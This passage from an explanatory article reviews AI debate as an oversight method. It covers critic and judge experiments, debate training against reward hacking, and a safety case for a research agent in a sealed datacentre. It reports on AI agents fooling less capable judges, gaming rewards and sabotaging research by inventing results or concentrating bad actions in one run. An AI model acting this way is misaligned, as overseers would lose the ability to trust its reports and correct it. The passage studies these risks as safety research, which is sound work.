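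The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often summarised its objection without testing it. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, probably because many of these disputes need only two statements. For example, if a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can check it at once.

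Rebuttals may matter more when the judge is weaker. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a less capable judge was easier to fool, but adding a reply by the first debater made up for this. With the standard judge, debate training raised the model's best accuracy on mathematics problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate training also kept accuracy steadier late in training, which may matter more than this gain because on many problems nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop.

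### What debate can offer an imperfect judge

A judge who makes mistakes can be misled without a debate too. If Alice alone chooses what the judge hears, she can exploit any error that favours her. With Bob present, she can exploit only the errors that he can't steer the debate away from or explain to the judge. This is a good reason to prefer debate to a single persuasive adviser, provided that Bob is competent and the judge listens to him, but the verdicts may still not be accurate enough to rely on.

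Buhl and colleagues work out what relying on them would require. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a sealed datacentre. It works for perhaps 12 hours, returns a paper and is then reset. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. Their argument has four parts:

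1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Agents that play the game this well give correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the second part, they imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and reply and has a judge consider every branch. They ask separately whether debate gives the same answers as this process and whether those answers are true. Better debaters would help only with the first question. If the judges share a bias, or if a term keeps changing its meaning, the process may also give false answers.

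The fourth part allows for some errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of 1% are bad, and sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions. If the errors are spread evenly, each run has ten bad actions, which is too few for sabotage. But the average would also be 1% if the agent behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. The case therefore needs evidence about individual runs, and a way to stop the agent from concentrating its errors in one of them.

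Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, better tools for judges, and rules that let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a system that already exists. Buhl and colleagues are closer to the engineers' practice, because they wrote their safety case before anyone had built the kind of system it covers and used it to decide what research to do next.
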